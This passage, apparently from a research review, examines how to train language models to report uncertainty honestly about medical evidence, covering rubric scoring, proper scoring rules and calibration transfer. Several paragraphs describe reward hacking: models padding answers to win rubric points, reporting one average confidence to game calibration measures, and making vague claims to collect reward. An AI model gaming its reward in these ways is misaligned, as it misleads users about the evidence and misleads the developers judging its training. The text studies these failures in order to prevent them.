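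*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which presents a method for training medical models with rubrics, gives an example in which a user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The rubric deducts 10 points for saying that the tea works as well as antidepressants. It awards 8 for explaining that the tea alone is not a sufficient treatment, and 7 for discussing the trials while preserving the uncertainty in their results. The original model made the false claim and earned neither reward, but after training it avoided the claim and earned both. This is one selected case, but it shows that a rubric can reward a specific hedge instead of a general tone of caution.

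Adding up points lets good content offset an overclaim. Suppose a rubric offers 40 points for useful content and deducts 10 for saying that an unproven treatment works. A thorough answer that earns all 40 points but makes this claim ends up with 30, or 75%. An honest answer that earns only 28 points scores 70%. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, contrasts this kind of scoring with its own, which requires answers to reach a threshold. When evidence is messy, a developer could disqualify any answer that overclaims, however much background information it includes.

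Models can learn to exploit weaknesses in how their answers are graded. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model's answers before and after training on rubrics, using a judge that did not see the criteria. The judge preferred the trained model's answers for completeness but the original model's for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. The losses were larger when a weaker model had checked the criteria during training. Most rubric items give credit for including something, so a model can gain points by adding material. A grader that marks down hedges during training would push the model further towards overclaiming.

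Rubrics can at least distinguish a useful hedge from an empty one. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores uncertainty on a five-point scale. An answer that includes "Please consult a doctor" but does not address the specific doubt gets a 2. Naming the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray, gets a 3. To get a 5, the answer must separate what is established, probable, possible and unresolved, and either suggest a way to reduce the uncertainty or explain why nobody can. The evasive answer about the sleep aid, with its "more research is needed", would probably get a 2.

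### When there is no answer key

Almost all of these methods depend on someone knowing the right answer, but nobody knows whether the sleep aid adds ten minutes of sleep. A grader using Kalai and colleagues' exam might also treat "the trials cannot settle this" as "I don't know" and give it no points, although it correctly describes the evidence. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should say "not enough information" with 100% confidence or make a guess with almost none. The first is better when the evidence is inconclusive, because it tells the user something true that she can act on. But to reward it, a developer needs a standard for deciding when the evidence is inconclusive, and there are at least four candidates.

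One possible target is the certainty that expert reviewers assign. The model could give a probability to each of GRADE's four levels, and a proper scoring rule could compare these with the reviewers' rating. *GAPS* (2025) moves in this direction. It criticises HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and the strength of the medical evidence, and builds its own criteria from clinical guidelines using GRADE. But this target would reward a model for reproducing one team's debatable choices. Two careful teams could rate the sleep aid trials and publish opposite sentences, and the model would lose points for agreeing with the team whose rating wasn't used as the target. A model could also score well without understanding the evidence. If most of the reviews in the training set rated their evidence as low, it could do well by always saying "low". Using several independent ratings,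 and grading the model's reasons along with the level, would reduce both problems.

A developer could instead ask many experts and reward the model for predicting how they divide. This works if the user wants to know what experts think, but it rewards popular answers even when they are wrong. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) illustrates the gap between agreement and accuracy with 20 imaginary questions. On each, 80% of the people asked choose the same option, but that option is right on only 15 questions, or 75%. The gap could be far wider among experts who learned the same mistake from the same textbooks. A model trained to match doctors' opinions would have undervalued streptokinase for years. In the football study, 20 of the 29 teams found a significant effect, but that does not make the effect 69% likely to be real. The developer must also choose the panel carefully,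 because including a few cranks would teach the model false balance.

Training can score a model's forecasts against later evidence, which depends less on present opinion. Suppose a model honestly gives a 30% chance that a large new trial of the sleep aid will find a gain of at least ten minutes, and the trial finds a gain of 12 minutes. The honest model has a Brier loss of 0.49, while an overconfident model that gave a 100% chance has a loss of zero. Scoring a single question can therefore reward lucky overconfidence. Over many questions where the chance of success really is 30%, the honest model's loss averages 0.21 and the overconfident model's averages 0.70, so the method needs a large number of questions.

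Training a model by scoring its forecasts against later trials requires a fair sample of trials. Researchers are more likely to run large trials of treatments that already look promising, so a model trained on those trials could overestimate other treatments. A new trial can also have the same flaws as the old ones, and an updated review may still find the evidence inconclusive. The results take years to arrive, and by then a newer model may have seen them in pretraining, in which case its forecasts would test its memory.

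Training can most easily reward agreement with the documents that the model received. A program can check this within minutes, and ConflictScore's reports are one form of such feedback. But a model could then earn full reward for accurately describing a misleading set of documents. For example, an assistant that had only the published antidepressant trials could write that nearly every trial had succeeded. The documents would support that claim, although the FDA judged only about half of the registered trials positive.

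The four targets fail in different ways, so a developer could combine three of them. Documents can show whether an answer reports the disagreement they contain. Expert ratings, with the experts' reasons, can show whether the answer gives that disagreement the right weight. Later results arrive too slowly and are too few to train on, but they could reveal whether the other two targets are teaching the model the wrong thing. This combination is a proposal, and it would require experts to rate many more questions than they have so far.

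### Scoring well without being informative

Even with a good target, a model may learn to score well by hedging everything equally instead of judging the evidence. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 30% chance on the other half. If it reports 60% confidence every time, it will be right 60% of the time and have no calibration error, but a user cannot tell which answers to check. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that reporting the average this way scores at least as well as honest reporting on several common calibration measures.

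Unlike calibration error, the Brier score penalises a model for always answering 60%. That answer has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while stating 90% and 30% where each applies gives an average of 0.15. Developers should therefore train with a proper scoring rule and use calibration error only to describe the results. They can also check how widely a model's confidence varies, as Band and colleagues did. Their model used a broad range of confidence levels, and its accuracy rose with its confidence.

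A model can also game the reward by making claims so vague that they are almost certain to be true. It could state "This sleep aid may help some people" with 99% confidence and collect nearly the full reward. Grading short answers against a key prevents this, because a vague reply does not match the key, but grading a paragraph claim by claim does not. Band and colleagues noticed a mild version in the biographies their model wrote, where accuracy improved partly because the claims were less precise. Their reward for readers' forecasts is a good defence when the reader's question is specific. Someone who has to estimate how many minutes of sleep the sleep aid adds will get little help from "may help some people", so the model will get little reward for writing it.

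A model can also learn to report its confidence honestly in numbers without changing its prose. By design, *LoVeC* does not penalise a false sentence as long as the number beside it is low, which makes errors easier to find and leaves the text fluent. But a reader who sees "The pill calms the nervous system" followed by a 2 out of 10 may remember the sentence and forget the number. If an app hides the numbers, the reader sees only the false claim. Developers could test for this problem by removing the numbers, asking people how sure the text sounds, and applying the scoring rule to their answers.

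### Does calibration learned on facts carry over to synthesis?

Developers have far more trivia and mathematics problems with known answers than rated bodies of evidence. It would help if a model that learned to report its uncertainty honestly on those problems also did so when describing a body of evidence. The closest tests train a model on one kind of question with an answer key and test it on another kind that also has one, and their results are mixed.

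Several studies suggest that calibration learned in one domain can carry over to others. Band and colleagues trained their model on trivia, and it remained better calibrated than competing models on biomedical questions and in biographies. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model only on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA. The model answered very few questions correctly, but its calibration rivalled that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. *CALIBER* (2026) also trained on mathematics and found better calibration on trivia and graduate-level science questions. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports some transfer from mathematics to factual questions.

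*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained programs to read a model's confidence from its internal calculations, but found no stable benefit when the programs were moved between factual recall, logic and mathematics. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a program that chose which answers to show did well on the trivia questions it had learned from. On a different set of factual questions, it still ranked the answers better, but its choices earned a negative score overall. A model may therefore still rank answers by reliability on new questions while misjudging how reliable they are.

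These experiments test whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong, but not whether it can weigh studies that disagree. That also requires recognising when the evidence is too weak for anyone to be sure. A model could learn to predict its own errors from a million trivia questions and still read a wide confidence interval as proof of no effect. Researchers could test whether the training carries over by giving a model the Cochrane questions in MedEvidence before and after training it with RLCR on trivia. They could then check whether it chose "uncertain effect" more often on the questions where the reviewers had, but not on the others.
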